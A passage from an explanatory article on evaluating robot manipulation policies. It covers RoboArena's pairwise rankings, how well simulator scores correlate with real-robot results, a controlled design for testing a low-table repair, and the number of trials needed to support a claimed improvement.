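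The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn such choices into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B to 1/(1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B))). Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because a task that is far too easy or too hard for both policies provides little evidence about which is better.

RoboArena checked its method by running all seven policies on every task, for 4,284 rollouts in total. Rankings from its 612 blind comparisons matched the full results better than rankings from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. The check somewhat favours RoboArena because its comparisons, unlike the conventional test, used the same tasks as the full results.

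RoboArena is useful to a developer mainly because its evaluators don't know what the repair was for, so their tasks include many that nobody targeted. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it makes changing one condition at a time difficult, so it cannot replace a test at low tables. They also warn that developers could over-optimise for any measure, including theirs, though they consider this less likely while robot policies remain limited.

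### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of trials, but how useful they are depends on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real robots, using five VLA models and nine tasks. The table shows the average correlation between simulated and real success rates, then how much each kind of change hurt the models. The damage scores run from 0 for the least damaging kind of change to 1 for the most damaging for each model, and the table averages them across models.

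| Test | Pearson correlation | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | – | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

The last four columns matter most for choosing training data. VLA-Arena's correlation is close to REALM's, but a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would collect data for rearranged scenes, while the real robots struggled most with unfamiliar objects. The real results are also uncertain because there were only five rollouts per model, task and kind of change.

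Light fine-tuning on data from REALM brought its scores closer to the real ones, raising the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. The paper warns that too much fine-tuning can hide poor generalisation, because the model learns fixed movements for the simulator. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces that risk by fine-tuning on simulated scenes other than the test scenes. It builds each test scene from a short video of a real one, and reports an average correlation of 0.9 with real results.

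Very high correlations between simulated and real results often come from very few policies. *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, with three policies per task. Three unrelated pairs of numbers would reach 0.98 about one time in sixteen. Its simulated success rates were also mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checks its rankings against real robots on a single task with three policies. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because four methods per task give unstable rankings. But a pooled correlation can be high merely because the same tasks are hard in simulation and in reality.

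Evaluating a repair is also harder than the comparisons in most of these studies. Errors of a few percentage points barely lower the correlation between estimated and actual success rates when policies range from 10 to 90 per cent, but they can reverse the order of two versions of one model that succeed 70 and 74 per cent of the time.

### A fair test of the low-table repair

To test the cup robot's repair fairly, the developer needs the original model and two trained copies. The targeted copy trains on the old data and 300 new demonstrations at low tables. The control copy trains for the same number of steps on the same old data and 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. RoboART did not compare its repair with such a control.

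| Test scenes | Models compared | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low tables in new kitchens | Targeted and original | Total improvement |
| Low tables in new kitchens | Targeted and control | Benefit of choosing low tables |
| Ordinary tables and the drawer | Targeted and original | Forgetting |
| Conditions absent from all the training data | Targeted and control | Wider generalisation |

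Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend interleaving trials of the models within one session, so that changes in daylight or camera position affect all of them. The evaluator should not know which model is running, and should not be the person who recorded the demonstrations, because that person knows how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. Overlaying a stored photograph of each starting position on the camera view helps the evaluator reproduce it.

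Someone other than the evaluator should define success in detail before the evaluation. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success. For this task, success might mean that the cup stands upright on the tray and the gripper has let go within 60 seconds.

The evaluator should also record how each attempt fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. One policy failed mostly through bad grasps or drops, while the other grasped the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. If these had been the same policy before and after a repair to its grasp, the success rates alone would not have shown that the repair worked.

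The forgetting test needs the most trials, because failing to find a significant loss does not show that there was none. If both models truly succeed 95 per cent of the time on ordinary tables, ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points with 80 per cent power takes about 235 trials per model.

### What careful testing costs

With 93 trials per model for the other comparisons, the whole test takes 935 trials, or about 47 hours at three minutes each. Few developers could do this after every change. *X2Real* (2026) points out that the number of robots and test sites limits real-world evaluation just when developers have many checkpoints and settings to compare.

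Testing more conditions with fewer trials each would find more faults for the same effort. In 935 trials, a developer could try 233 conditions four times each. If the robot's true success rate in a condition is 10 per cent, it will succeed at most once in four attempts about 95 per cent of the time, so the search would catch most severe failures. Kanwal and colleagues argue for a shift in this direction, from measuring performance on fixed tasks to actively seeking failures, and they are probably right when the goal is to find faults. A false alarm leads to an hour or so of unnecessary demonstrations, and retesting the old model can catch it before anyone records them.

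Rough tests are a poor way to decide which version of a model to keep. If two versions both have a true success rate of 50 per cent and get 20 trials each, the new one will score higher 44 per cent of the time. Even if the new version's true rate were 45 per cent, it would still score higher in almost a third of such tests. A developer who accepts every apparent improvement will therefore keep many useless changes and some harmful ones.

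The number of trials should depend on the decision. Short tests and simulation are enough to discard weak checkpoints, and a sequential test can confirm a large improvement quickly. Confirming a five-point gain near the top of the scale takes hundreds of trials, which may not be worthwhile if the new version costs no more to run and has passed the forgetting test. The developer could reasonably deploy it without those trials, but would have no basis for reporting it as an improvement.
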